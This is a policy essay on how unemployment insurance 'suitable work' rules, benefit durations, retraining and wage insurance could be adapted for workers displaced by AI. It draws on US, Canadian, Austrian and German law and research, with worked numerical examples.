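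Claimants must also search for work throughout every week and give the state a verifiable written record. Someone with poor prospects has to look for all kinds of work she is capable of, including work below her skills and usual pay. She can lose benefit for failing to do so even if nobody offers her a job. In a mass displacement, this duty would probably affect more people than the rule on refusals. But the regulation ties the required effort to the number of employers and openings in the local labour market, and it exempts people in approved training.

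### Why the extra weeks might never come

A state must pay Extended Benefits when its insured unemployment rate over 13 weeks is at least 5 per cent and at least 120 per cent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. The rate is the number of people claiming ordinary benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers.

Job losses in one occupation could easily fall short of the 5 per cent threshold. In a state with 3 million covered jobs, that threshold is 150,000 claimants, and the 10,000 bookkeepers would add only a third of a percentage point to the rate. Graduates who cannot find a first job are not counted, because they have no claim. People who have exhausted their ordinary benefit are no longer counted, so the rate can fall while they are still unemployed.

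The comparison with earlier years causes trouble if the job losses are permanent. Suppose AI raises a state's insured rate from 2 to 6 per cent and it stays there:

- First year: 6 ÷ 2 = 300 per cent of the earlier average
- Second year: 6 ÷ 4 = 150 per cent
- Third year: 6 ÷ 6 = 100 per cent

The extra weeks would stop in the third year, even though no more people had found work. States can adopt another trigger based on total unemployment, which does count graduates who are looking for work. It requires a rate of at least 6.5 per cent that is also at least 10 per cent higher than in one of the previous two years. Only an optional trigger, set at 6 per cent insured unemployment, requires no comparison with earlier years.

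Where the programme does apply, it gives the fewest extra weeks to people whose ordinary benefits were shortest. It normally adds half as many weeks as the claimant has already had, up to 13. A claimant therefore gets 13 more weeks in a state that pays for 26, but only six in a state that pays for 12. In states that have adopted the total unemployment trigger, an unemployment rate of 8 per cent or more can raise the 13 weeks to 20 and the six to just under ten.

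According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Extended Benefits has played a very limited role since 1970 because its triggers are flawed, and Congress has instead passed temporary extensions nine times. Such an extension would reach displaced workers only if Congress acted before their benefits ran out.

### When benefits run out before an offer arrives

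The length of the benefit can matter more to a displaced worker than the definition of suitable work. If job offers arrive at random, once every *m* months on average, the chance of receiving none during *t* months of benefit is:

e^(−t/m)

The table uses the two rates from the earlier example of the translator, an offer every five months and an offer every 20.

| Chance of no offer before benefits end | 12 weeks of benefit | 26 weeks of benefit |
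|---|---:|---:|
| An offer every 5 months | 58% | 30% |
| An offer every 20 months | 87% | 74% |

If claimants received an offer every 20 months on average, only 13 per cent of those in a state with 12 weeks of benefits would receive one before their benefits ended. Changing the suitability test could affect only those claimants. Extending benefits to 26 weeks would give 14 more weeks of income to most of the others. The calculation leaves out referrals to vacancies, which may be more frequent than offers.

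Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) lists Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina among those that have cut the maximum to 12. Recent job searches have often lasted longer than 12 weeks. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, reported in September 2025 that finding a new job took six months on average, a month longer than before the pandemic. Six months is about as long as a 26-week benefit lasts. A few very long searches can raise the average, so the median is also useful. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts the median time that jobseekers had been unemployed at 9.1 weeks in 2019 and 16.5 weeks in 2021. These people were still looking, so their full searches were longer.

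Nearly four in ten people now run out of benefits before they find a job, according to Horsley's *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one* (2026). In Oregon, more than 3,000 people a month have run out since the spring, the most since 2021 (The Portland Focal, *Long-Term Unemployment Rises in Oregon as Thousands Exhaust Jobless Benefits*, 2026). Yet the state's unemployment rate is below 5 per cent, too low to trigger Extended Benefits. When hiring is weak, people can therefore run out of benefits while the unemployment rate stays too low to give them more weeks. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks and would change the triggers.

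Displacement by AI could make job searches even longer. Equitable Growth notes that people with similar skills might lose their jobs in several industries at once and then compete with each other for work. It also cites research from the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions showing that household income and spending fell dramatically after people's unemployment benefits ran out, unless they could move to other programmes such as food assistance.

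Many unemployed Americans never receive unemployment benefits. Munis cites official figures for 2022 showing that nearly 75 per cent of unemployed people did not apply, and only about 55 per cent of those who applied received benefits. These figures imply that about 14 per cent of unemployed people received them. Over half of those who did not apply thought they were ineligible. Workers with more education and higher pay are more likely to apply, so displaced office workers may receive benefits at a higher rate than average.

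The number of recipients can also fall while unemployment rises. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent during 2025, but the number of people who applied and qualified for benefits fell by 12.8 per cent, according to the National Employment Law Project's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*.

### What changes in the assistance tier

Most Americans who exhaust their unemployment insurance receive no further benefit, so no suitable-work test applies to them. In Austria and Germany, people who still need support can move to another benefit, but they then have less freedom to refuse work.

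*Notstandshilfe*, Austria's assistance tier, has no wage floor based on past pay, so the translator who was offered care work at 62.5 per cent of her old pay can refuse it only until her insurance benefit runs out. At 45, with a long work record, she has 39 weeks of benefit. A colleague aged 39 with the same record has 30 weeks, so she would have to accept the job nine weeks earlier.

In Germany, running out of unemployment benefit changes the test less, because from the seventh month of unemployment a job's pay after expenses already has to match only the benefit. Claimants who move to basic income support lose even that floor, since section 10 of the Second Book of the Social Code requires them in principle to accept any work, with exceptions for matters such as health and care. If a partner's income disqualifies the bookkeeper from this support, the office has no benefit to withhold when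 she refuses the warehouse job.

AI-displaced workers are likely to reach this point more often than other claimants if their old occupation has few vacancies and they need time to train for another. A government could try to protect their skills with a generous occupation test, but the test would help them little if insurance benefits ended before suitable jobs appeared.

### Earlier shocks: robots and the pandemic

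Brollo (2024), in *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*, studied whether more generous insurance helped American workers when factories adopted industrial robots between 2000 and 2007. She compared local labour markets with different exposure to robots, and divided states by the largest total benefit a claimant could receive. One additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points and average hourly pay by about 0.8 per cent. Pay fell about two-thirds less in the more generous states than in the others, but employment fell by a similar amount in both.

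Brollo's explanation is that better benefits gave displaced workers time to find jobs that matched their skills. That fits the theoretical case for letting claimants be selective, but the employment result suggests that benefits do not necessarily create vacancies. The study is less informative about benefit length, because most states then paid for about 26 weeks and differed mainly in the weekly amount. The gain in pay was also concentrated among workers without a college degree, whereas AI threatens the jobs of many graduates. States with generous benefits may also have differed in other ways that protected wages.

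When the pandemic began in spring 2020, new claims in the United States rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, and nearly every state's computer system crashed, according to the National Employment Law Project. Congress added weeks of benefits, raised weekly payments and covered self-employed people. Equitable Growth reports that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 per cent, but states differed widely, with 90 per cent in California and 25 per cent in Florida.

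Many states relaxed their work-search rules, since few employers were hiring and looking for a job could be dangerous. Refusing work was more contentious, and in April 2020 Republican governors began to demand that people return to work or lose their benefits. In January 2021, President Biden ordered the Labor Department to ensure that workers could refuse unsafe jobs and remain eligible. By May, with businesses reopening and labour-force figures disappointing, he stressed that claimants had to accept suitable work and encouraged states to restore their search rules in full. Montana had already announced that it would leave the federal programmes, and other Republican-led states followed. The programmes ended that September.

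The pandemic showed that governments can change benefit conditions quickly when jobs disappear, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Health was already a recognised reason to refuse work, so the 2021 order applied an existing principle to a new danger. Governments could also relax the search rules temporarily because restaurants and shops would reopen. If AI ended bookkeeping, there would be no reopening after which to restore the old rules.

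The programme for self-employed people also shows how hard it is to limit a benefit to one cause of unemployment. Claimants had to be out of work because of COVID-19, but several states asked about this only on the first claim. In autumn 2020 the Labor Department told those states that they needed a reason from each claimant for every week. They then had to go back to everyone they had paid, and to treat people who did not reply as overpaid even if the request had never reached them. Limiting an emergency benefit to AI displacement would be harder still, because a bookkeeper may never learn whether a firm stopped hiring because of AI, high interest rates or a lost customer. Paying extra weeks to every claimant in a region with few vacancies would avoid the need to establish the cause.

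## Ways to rewrite the suitable-work test

A legislature that wants to adapt its suitable-work test to AI can change how long a claimant may refuse work outside her old occupation, how the law defines that occupation, or how much a new job must pay. Canada changed all three in January 2013 and repealed most of the changes in July 2016. The government was worried about labour shortages, not AI, but its scheme is a useful precedent for several of the options below.

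### Canada's rules from 2013 to 2016

Before 2013, Canadian claimants could limit their search to their usual occupation and pay. The *Regulations Amending the Employment Insurance Regulations* (2012), published in the Canada Gazette with the government's reasons, replaced this with rules that sorted claimants by how long they had paid into the fund and how much they had drawn from it. The percentages in the table are the lowest share of past earnings that a suitable job could pay.

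| Claimant | Record | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–18 | After week 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tenured | Paid at least 30% of the maximum annual premium in 7 of the last 10 years; drew under 36 weeks of benefit in the last 5 | Same occupation, 90% | Same occupation, 90% | Similar occupation, 80% |
| Occasional | Everyone else | Same occupation, 90% | Similar occupation, 80% | Any work, 70% |
| Frequent | At least three claims and over 60 weeks of benefit in the last 5 years | Similar occupation, 80% | Any work, 70% | Any work, 70% |

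A similar occupation was one the claimant was qualified for, with duties comparable to her old ones. "Any work" included jobs she could learn after starting. She had to accept a commute of up to an hour each way, or longer if she had commuted longer before or if people in her area commonly did. According to the Government of Canada's *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles Chapter 9*, she also had to accept nights, shifts and part-time work from the start of her claim, with few exceptions.

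The bookkeeper, with twelve years of contributions, could have refused the warehouse job for her whole claim. A colleague with two years' experience would have had to take it from week 19 if it paid 70 per cent of his old wage. The government chose week 19 because that was the length of the average claim. But an average across all occupations is a poor guide to any one of them, and the colleague would have had to widen his search in the same week whether his occupation was hiring or had disappeared.

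The scheme had little chance to influence claimants because few knew about it. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Connecting Canadians with Available Jobs initiative* (2018), only about one in four focus-group participants remembered anything about the rules. A survey found no significant change in how people searched for work. The share of claims in which someone lost benefits for searching too little or refusing suitable work doubled, but only from 0.06 to 0.12 per cent.

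Long-tenured workers who stopped receiving benefits just after week 18, when they had to widen their search, had spent less time searching than those who stopped just before, and were less likely to move into a permanent job. This is weak evidence of harm, since people who leave at different times may differ in other ways. One study found that benefit use rose after the scheme began, while another found that it fell among occasional and frequent claimants, perhaps because the economy was recovering.

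Information sessions, where officers checked claimants' job-search records, had clearer results. Claimants whom the office sent to a session collected benefits for about one week less. But offices gave priority to claimants whose old occupations were most in demand, so the sessions might do less for people whose occupations AI has shrunk.

The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Employment Insurance Regulations* (2016) attributes the repeal to the categories being complicated, treating claimants unequally, and making some people accept lower pay together with a longer commute. The replacement has no fixed weeks or percentages. A claimant can refuse work outside her usual occupation if it pays less than she "might reasonably expect to obtain", given what she earned in that occupation or would have earned had she stayed in it. After "a reasonable interval", she can no longer refuse on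 this ground if the job meets the terms of a collective agreement or those that good employers offer. A caseworker can adapt this wording to a shrinking occupation, but a claimant can't know in advance when her protection will end.

### A longer protection period

The weeks and percentages in the draft rules below are illustrations. The simplest draft would read:

*In the first 26 weeks of insurance benefit, a job outside the claimant's previous occupation is not suitable.*

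This rule would help people in slowly declining occupations, who would have time to find one of the remaining vacancies. It would also help jobseekers who aren't claiming benefits, because fewer displaced office workers would compete with them for shop and warehouse jobs. The fund would pay more in benefits, and some employers would wait longer for staff. People whose occupation had collapsed could still take other work, but the rule might encourage them to wait for jobs that no longer exist. In a state that pays benefits for only 12 weeks, the last 14 weeks of protection would have no effect.

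A cheaper version would reserve the longer period for people with long contribution records:

*A claimant who has paid contributions in at least seven of the last ten years has 26 weeks of protection. Other claimants have six.*

The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Career Transition Assistance Initiative* reports that long-tenured workers lose much more in earnings than other unemployed people and that the loss persists, which is a reason to favour them. But the rule would leave out most workers in their early twenties, whose employment in AI-exposed US occupations has fallen most.

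Copying Canada's limits on past benefit use would also hurt people who repeatedly lose jobs to AI. Suppose a man loses three office jobs in five years and draws 21 weeks of benefits each time. Those 63 weeks would have made him a frequent claimant on his next claim, and he would have had to accept any work from week seven. A rule for workers displaced by AI should therefore count years of contributions and ignore past claims.

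### Protection that depends on vacancies

A third draft would adjust the period to the state of the occupation:

*Protection lasts 13 weeks. It lasts 26 weeks if a general slump has reduced vacancies in the occupation, and four weeks if the employment service has published a finding that the occupation is disappearing.*

Some arithmetic shows why vacancies matter. Suppose the bookkeeper can take the warehouse job at 1,600 a month now or wait another month on her benefit of 1,200. Waiting costs her 400. If she then receives an offer of a bookkeeping job at 2,400, she gains 800 a month for as long as that job lasts. With a monthly chance *p* of an offer and a job that lasts *D* months, waiting pays for her if:

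p × 800 × D > 400

For her and the fund together, waiting costs the whole warehouse wage, so the condition is:

p × 800 × D > 1,600

If the bookkeeping job would last two years, she gains only if the monthly chance of an offer is above about 2 per cent, and the two together gain only if it is above about 8 per cent. A 20 per cent chance, or one offer every five months on average, meets both conditions. A 5 per cent chance, or one offer every 20 months, meets only hers. If AI would end the bookkeeping job after one year instead of two, both thresholds double.

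The calculation leaves out tax. It assumes that the warehouse job will still be open next month and that she would stop looking for bookkeeping work once she took it. It also overstates the joint cost if another jobseeker would fill the warehouse job anyway.

The employment service would have to determine whether vacancies in an occupation have fallen because of a slump or because the occupation is disappearing. In a slump, hiring usually falls in many occupations and businesses sell less. If AI is replacing workers, hiring can fall while output grows, as has happened in the US finance and information sectors since late 2022. But firms may also automate during a recession and never refill the lost jobs.

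A wrong finding that an occupation is disappearing could push people out of it for good, while a wrong finding that it is in a slump costs some extra months of benefits. The law should therefore require stronger evidence to shorten protection than to lengthen it. That evidence should be actual hiring rather than forecasts, which were badly wrong about radiologists. A claimant with recent interviews in her occupation should also be able to challenge a finding that it is disappearing.

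Much of the data already exists in the United States. The National Employment Law Project (NELP) notes that state workforce agencies track which industries are growing or shrinking and publish long-term projections. It also warns of "ghost jobs", which employers advertise but do not intend to fill, and of fraudsters who pose as employers. Counting advertisements could therefore overstate demand in a shrinking occupation. Records of people starting jobs would be more reliable than advertisements, provided that offices separated beginners from experienced workers.

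This draft would help people who are unemployed during a slump, but people in disappearing occupations would lose weeks of protection. That loss would be easier to justify if they could still refuse jobs that used none of their skills.

### Skills in place of job titles

The law could protect those skills by defining the old occupation more broadly:

*During the protection period, a job is suitable only if it uses most of the skilled tasks of the claimant's previous job, whatever its title.*

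Canada's definition of "similar occupation" was a step in this direction, but the regulations did not explain how to compare duties. An office should weight tasks by the training they require, because comparing hours alone can be misleading. Suppose the bookkeeper spent 50 per cent of her time entering transactions, 40 per cent reconciling and preparing accounts, and 10 per cent chasing payments. Measured in hours, a data-entry job shares 50 per cent of her old work and a job checking AI-prepared accounts shares 40 per cent. But the checking job is much closer to her occupation, because it uses the part of her old work that took her years to learn.

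This rule would help someone whose occupation has disappeared but whose skills are still useful. The bookkeeper could hold out for work in payroll or auditing, whereas Austria's protection covers only a return to bookkeeping. She would also have to accept such work at once. The rule would probably hurt people whose skills are common to many badly paid jobs. For example, an office might decide that a translator's language skills make call-centre work suitable.

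### A wage floor based on current pay

Past earnings become a poor guide once AI has changed what an occupation pays. A floor could instead follow the current market:

*A job must pay at least 90 per cent of what the claimant could now expect to earn in the best-paid work realistically open to her in the area.*

The programmer from the earlier pay example used to earn $2,500 a week, but programming jobs now pay $1,400. Her floor would be $1,260, between Kentucky's $751 and Iowa's $1,500. She would have to accept programming work at the new rate but could refuse a warehouse job at $680. The data-entry clerk could earn $450 in her old occupation or $680 in a warehouse. Her floor would be $612, so she could refuse data entry.

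Canada's current wording sounds similar, but it compares the pay for a job in another occupation with pay in the claimant's usual one, so the clerk could not cite warehouse wages to refuse data entry.

Employers could cut pay, which would lower the floor. A second floor, such as half of past earnings, would limit the drop. For the programmer, this second floor would be $1,250, and it would apply once programming pay fell below about $1,390. Programmers who might have found one of the few jobs at the old rate would still have less time to look for it.

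### Suspending the test

If a region has very few vacancies, the law could stop penalties for a time:

*While a region has more than four unemployed people per vacancy, the office may not penalise a claimant for refusing work outside her occupation. The ordinary test returns once the ratio has been below three for three months.*

In the earlier example of mass displacement, 10,000 bookkeepers and 8,500 other jobseekers compete for 4,000 jobs, or about 4.6 people per job. The protective rule left only 100 more jobs empty than the loose one. Suspending the test would therefore reduce employment in the region only slightly, and it would leave more of the warehouse and shop jobs to people without a claim. The fund would bear most of the cost, and employers with unpopular jobs, such as night shifts in care homes, might struggle to fill them.

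A job shortage caused by AI, unlike the one in the pandemic, might not end. Anthropic has warned that if AI could replace human labour across most of the economy, retraining and job matching might not restore full employment. The suspension could then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Requiring the legislature to renew it every two years would make legislators decide openly whether to keep it. A suspension also doesn't help people whose benefits have run out.

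### Stricter rules from the start

Supporters of stricter rules would drop the protection period:

*From the first day, any job the claimant can do is suitable if it pays more than her benefit.*

In 2012 the Canadian government made the main arguments for moving in this direction, though it did not go this far. It said that employers were short of workers, and that claimants' duties were so vague that they could ignore jobs outside their usual occupation and the rules were hard to enforce. It expected tighter enforcement to stop benefits for 8,000 more people and save $33 million a year, with administrative costs of $7.2 million.

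The later evaluation supports part of this case. About 13 to 14 per cent of regular claimants laid off in 2010 or 2011 did not look for work and gave no valid reason. In 2012, people filed about 19 new claims for every new post the government approved for a temporary foreign worker, although nobody knows how many claimants had the skills for those posts.

AI strengthens the argument for moving claimants into other work early, because a claimant whose old job is not coming back avoids months of unemployment by moving sooner. If the rule applies to everyone, officials don't have to predict which occupations will survive. The unemployment insurance fund and employers with hard-to-fill jobs would also gain.

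But the rule would put the same pressure on a bookkeeper who already had three interviews. If she took the warehouse job, she could face a lasting pay loss like the one sanctions caused in Sweden, and where jobs were scarce she might only displace another applicant. The Canadian figure on people who weren't searching is a reason to check whether claimants search, but it doesn't justify the rule because it doesn't show which jobs the other 86 per cent should have to accept.

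### NELP's standards for American states

The National Employment Law Project wants a pay test that protects the claimant's previous wage and does not loosen during a claim. Its model is Delaware, where a job is unsuitable if it pays substantially less than similar local work. That rule alone would not protect the previous wage of someone who has to change occupation.

NELP would have states judge distance by the cost and length of the journey, by car or public transport, compared with the claimant's old commute. It also cites Maine, where claimants can use family obligations as a reason to refuse a shift that falls mostly between midnight and 5 a.m. NELP would extend this rule to any available shift that a claimant's care arrangements rule out.

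Other proposals would change how states apply the test. States would explain it in plain terms and in several languages, which might have helped in Canada, where few people understood the rules. They would also close the websites and hotlines that let the public report people for refusing work, because these encourage false reports and add work for overstretched staff.

NELP's standards would help workers who can expect to return to their old pay, and low-paid workers who might otherwise have to take even worse jobs. But like any permanent floor at past pay, they would work badly for workers whose occupation has collapsed.

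### What each option needs and how it could fail

| Option | Data it needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer period for everyone | Previous occupation and date of claim | Few people return to their occupation in the added weeks |
| Longer period for long contributors | Contribution records | Most claimants from shrinking occupations do not qualify |
| Period that depends on vacancies | Hiring by occupation, region and experience | Occupations listed as disappearing start hiring again |
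| Skill overlap | Current descriptions of the tasks in each job | Tribunals disagree about the same pair of jobs |
| Floor based on current pay | Starting pay of recent recruits | The floor keeps falling, or few vacancies reach it |
| Suspension | Jobseekers and genuine vacancies by region | Posts stay empty although many claimants could fill them |
| Stricter rules from the start | Pay and job length after benefit ends | People soon return to benefit, or their pay stays low |
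| NELP's standards | Local pay and the claimant's last wage | More people run out of benefit without a suitable offer |

### Should a claimant have to prove that AI took her job?

All of these drafts apply regardless of why the claimant lost her job. A government could limit the more generous drafts to people displaced by AI, but it would then need a way to identify those people.

Suppose a firm with five bookkeepers loses a large customer, buys AI software in the same month and dismisses three of them. To decide whether AI was the cause, the unemployment office would have to work out how many bookkeepers the firm would have kept without the software. The bookkeepers can't know this, and the firm may not know either. The question is even harder if the firm never used AI but lost the customer to a rival that did.

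Employers' statements have not settled whether AI is contributing to layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and to name the technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in about a year and none blamed AI or automation. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that they included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI. AI may have played no part in these layoffs, or the companies may not have wanted to admit that it did. The notices also miss small firms, because the threshold for a mass layoff is 50 workers, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

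The United States has long experience of a similar test for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offered them training and extra income support. U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* (2022) describes the procedure. Two workers, their union, their employer or a state official could file a petition for a group of workers. In an import case, investigators had to find three things:

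- the firm's sales or production had fallen;
- imports of competing goods or services had risen;
- the rise had "contributed importantly" to both the job losses and the firm's decline.

Imports of goods at least pass through customs, where officials count them. No comparable record exists of the work that AI does.

Even so, the trade test often excluded the workers it was meant to help. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, writes that the original 1962 law required imports resulting from trade agreements to be the major cause of the job loss. In more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications. After Congress relaxed the standard in 1974, officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

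The results still depended on who was deciding. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Leibenluft also cites research showing that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006.

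Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024), petitions covering 150,058 workers were still awaiting investigation in December 2024.

Delay would do even more damage to a right to refuse work. The 1974 law gave officials 60 days to decide on a petition, which is more than half of Austria's 100-day protection period. An office can pay a late benefit in arrears, but the bookkeeper has to answer the warehouse's job offer right away. She faces a sanction if she refuses and the office later finds that AI did not cause her job loss, and a finding in her favour comes too late if she has already taken the job.

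A government could put the burden on employers instead. Since 1973, Canada has required some employers to give notice of job losses from technological change, but according to the magazine Policy Options, the duty covers only about 6 per cent of the workforce. A government could widen the duty and presume that AI caused a dismissal unless the employer showed otherwise. Employers would have little reason to contest the presumption unless it cost them money or embarrassed them.

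Where help is not universal, Leibenluft suggests presuming eligibility for everyone who loses a job in certain high-risk occupations or industries. This avoids individual investigations, but someone has to draw up the list of occupations and industries, and a single AI exposure score is a poor basis for it. He would rather make most help available to all displaced workers, since it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more generously than a low-paid one laid off for another reason.

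Other critics oppose separate schemes. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility criteria among the difficulties of an unemployment programme solely for people who lose jobs to AI. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab wrote in The Argument, "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders."

A more basic objection to basing the suitable-work test on the cause of a job loss is that the cause reveals little about the claimant's chances of finding similar work. One bookkeeper may lose her job to AI while dozens of nearby firms are still hiring bookkeepers. Another may lose hers because her employer went bankrupt, after AI has already replaced bookkeepers everywhere else. A test based on cause would give special treatment only to the first, although the second is far less likely to return to her occupation.

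## Paying people to retrain or to take lower-paid work

Even if the warehouse job counts as suitable, the bookkeeper may have better options than packing boxes for lower pay or losing her benefit. Taking an approved course can suspend her duty to accept work. Or she could take the job and receive wage insurance, which would cover part of the difference between her old pay and the new. Both options make her decision less harsh without, in principle, changing the suitable-work test.

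### When a course excuses a claimant from taking a job

Section 3304(a) of the US Internal Revenue Code sets conditions that state unemployment insurance laws must meet. Under one of them, a state may not deny someone benefits because she is in training that the state agency has approved. During that training, the state also may not deny her benefits for being unavailable for work, not searching for a job or refusing one. If the warehouse makes its offer while the bookkeeper is taking an approved auditing course, she can turn it down without losing her benefits.

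But each state decides which courses to approve, and the federal exemption does not lengthen the benefit. In a state that pays for 12 weeks, someone on a 40-week course has no insurance income for the last 28.

Germany's rules are more generous about time. Under section 144 of the Third Book of the Social Code, a claimant keeps her unemployment benefit during a course that the employment agency funds, even though she is not available for work. Every two days on the course count as only one day of her entitlement, so an eight-month course uses up four months of it.

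A claimant who arranges her own course has much less protection. If the agency merely consents to the course, section 139 requires her to declare that she will leave it as soon as a job comes up, and to agree this with the training provider. She could then have to give up her auditing course because of the warehouse's offer.

The bookkeeper therefore needs approval before the job offer arrives. The German agency has discretion over which courses to fund, and an official might decide that she doesn't need one because she could start in a warehouse tomorrow. The official would in effect be deciding that warehouse work is good enough for her, without applying the wage floor or any other suitability test.

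### Senator Wyden's bill

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on job loss from AI, many of which would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Senator Ron Wyden published a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. Its Transition Wages programme would go further by supporting workers displaced by AI while they retrain for higher-paying jobs, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

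The committee's announcement does not say how long this support would last, and press accounts differ. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a report of income support for up to two years in Roll Call, which covers Congress. The duration matters for the choice of course, because 26 weeks on top of 26 weeks of ordinary benefit would cover a one-year certificate but only half of a two-year nursing degree.

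The bill would also extend benefits in downturns. Blake reports that they could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. Job losses in one occupation might never push unemployment that high. A separate jobseeker's allowance would support people not covered by regular insurance, including gig workers. It might help the accounting graduate with no contribution record, although the Senate Finance Committee does not mention graduates.

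Section 119 of the U.S. Senate bill is headed "Suitable work", so Wyden evidently wants to change federal law on the subject, but the committee's announcement does not mention a new definition. Other parts of the bill would change what claimants may refuse. Under section 104, a state could not penalise someone solely for the number of hours she seeks, as long as she wants at least 20 a week or half her usual hours, whichever is less. The bookkeeper could then probably refuse full-time work and study for half of each day.

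Section 102 would raise the weekly benefit to at least 75 per cent of average weekly pay in the claimant's best quarter, up to the state's maximum. This would raise any wage floor that depends on the benefit. In Kentucky, the translator's benefit would rise from $658 to at least the current maximum of $746. The state's wage floor, 120 per cent of the benefit, would then rise from $790 to $895, so the dispatch job at $823 would no longer be automatically suitable, even if she could do it from home. Kentucky could respond by lowering the percentage.

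The bill also gives people a modest incentive to take part-time work. When a state reduces a benefit because of part-time earnings, it would have to ignore earnings worth at least a third of the benefit. Suppose the data-entry clerk who used to earn $600 a week receives a $450 benefit and finds a part-time job paying $300. The state ignores $150 of her earnings and deducts the other $150 from her benefit, leaving her with $300 in benefits and $300 in wages, as much as she earned before.

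States would have until January 2028 to adopt these standards. Blake notes that the draft could struggle to pass the Republican-controlled Finance Committee without bipartisan support.

### Whether retraining raises earnings

*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) linked college transcripts to the earnings of people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s. A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. A year of technical, mathematical or scientific courses raised them by 14 and 29 per cent, while less technical courses had little or no effect. People chose their own courses, so some of these differences may reflect who enrolled.

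The table applies the women's figures to the bookkeeper. She can take the warehouse job at 1,600 a month, or study for a year on her benefit of 1,200 a month and then earn more than the warehouse wage, with the gain taken from the women's figures. Studying costs her 400 a month in lost income, or 4,800 over the year. Counting the benefit the fund pays, it costs her and the fund together the whole warehouse wage, or 19,200. The calculation leaves out tax and tuition, and it assumes that her benefit lasts the full year.

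| Gain in pay after the course | Extra pay a month | Time for her to recover her cost | Time to recover the joint cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13% (average course) | 208 | 23 months | 92 months |
| 29% (technical course) | 464 | 10 months | 41 months |

If AI took over her new occupation after three years, either course would still have paid off for her, but not for her and the fund combined. A 60-year-old claimant might retire before an average course had recovered its combined cost to the claimant and the fund.

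Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compares similar workers who were approved or denied Trade Adjustment Assistance largely by chance, because some investigators approved more petitions than others. Workers whose petitions were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year than those who were denied. The programme provided income support as well as training, so training may not account for the whole gain.

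In a randomised trial, however, access to training funds did not raise earnings over 30 months. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) compared clients of American job centres who had access to the funds with clients who received only the centres' other help. Some people in the second group found training elsewhere, which makes any benefit harder to detect, and 30 months may be too short for a long course to raise earnings.

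The research therefore supports funding some courses, particularly technical ones, for people with many working years left. It gives much less support for retraining every displaced office worker. Most of it also predates generative AI, and AI may now supply some of the technical skills that paid well in the 1990s.

### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance needs no forecast of which skills will pay. Suppose the translator who used to earn €4,000 a month takes the care job at €2,500, and a scheme pays half the gap for two years:

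(4,000 − 2,500) × 0.5 = €750 a month

Her total income is €3,250 before tax, or 81 per cent of her old pay. If her wage does not change, the scheme pays her €18,000 in all. The table shows what happens if her wage instead rises to €2,800 at the start of the second year.

| Monthly amount | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wage | €2,500 | €2,800 | €2,800 |
| Gap from old pay | €1,500 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
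| Wage insurance | €750 | €600 | €0 |
| Total | €3,250 | €3,400 | €2,800 |

Her €300 pay rise leaves her only €150 better off in the second year, because the payment falls as her wage grows. Her monthly income then drops by €600 in the third year. Wage insurance gives her time to adjust to lower pay but does not restore her old standard of living.

In month 8 of the German example, the care job brought in about €205 a month more than the worker's benefit, before expenses. An untaxed payment of €750 a month would raise the difference to about €955, making the job much more attractive.

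A legislature would have to decide whether the payment counts towards the wage floor. The translator's first Austrian floor is €3,200, and the care job would meet it from the first day if the law counted the €750. The payment, meant to make lower-paid work attractive, would then also make it compulsory, much as the Swiss compensation payments do. Leaving the payment out would leave the choice to the translator, though the fund would pay more in benefits if she waited for a better offer.

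### What happened in the United States

From 2002, Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over. The scheme paid up to half of lost wages for up to two years, according to NBER's research summary, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. In the paper of the same title, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) linked petitions under the programme to Census Bureau records of workers and their employers. Like Nekoei and Weber in Austria, they compared people just above and just below an age limit, who should be alike in most other ways. According to the summary, they also allowed for the possibility that other public programmes treat older people differently.

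People who qualified were more likely to be in work in the short run and earned more in total over the longer run. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the earnings gain to shorter periods without a job. They also found that the programme paid for itself, even under conservative assumptions.

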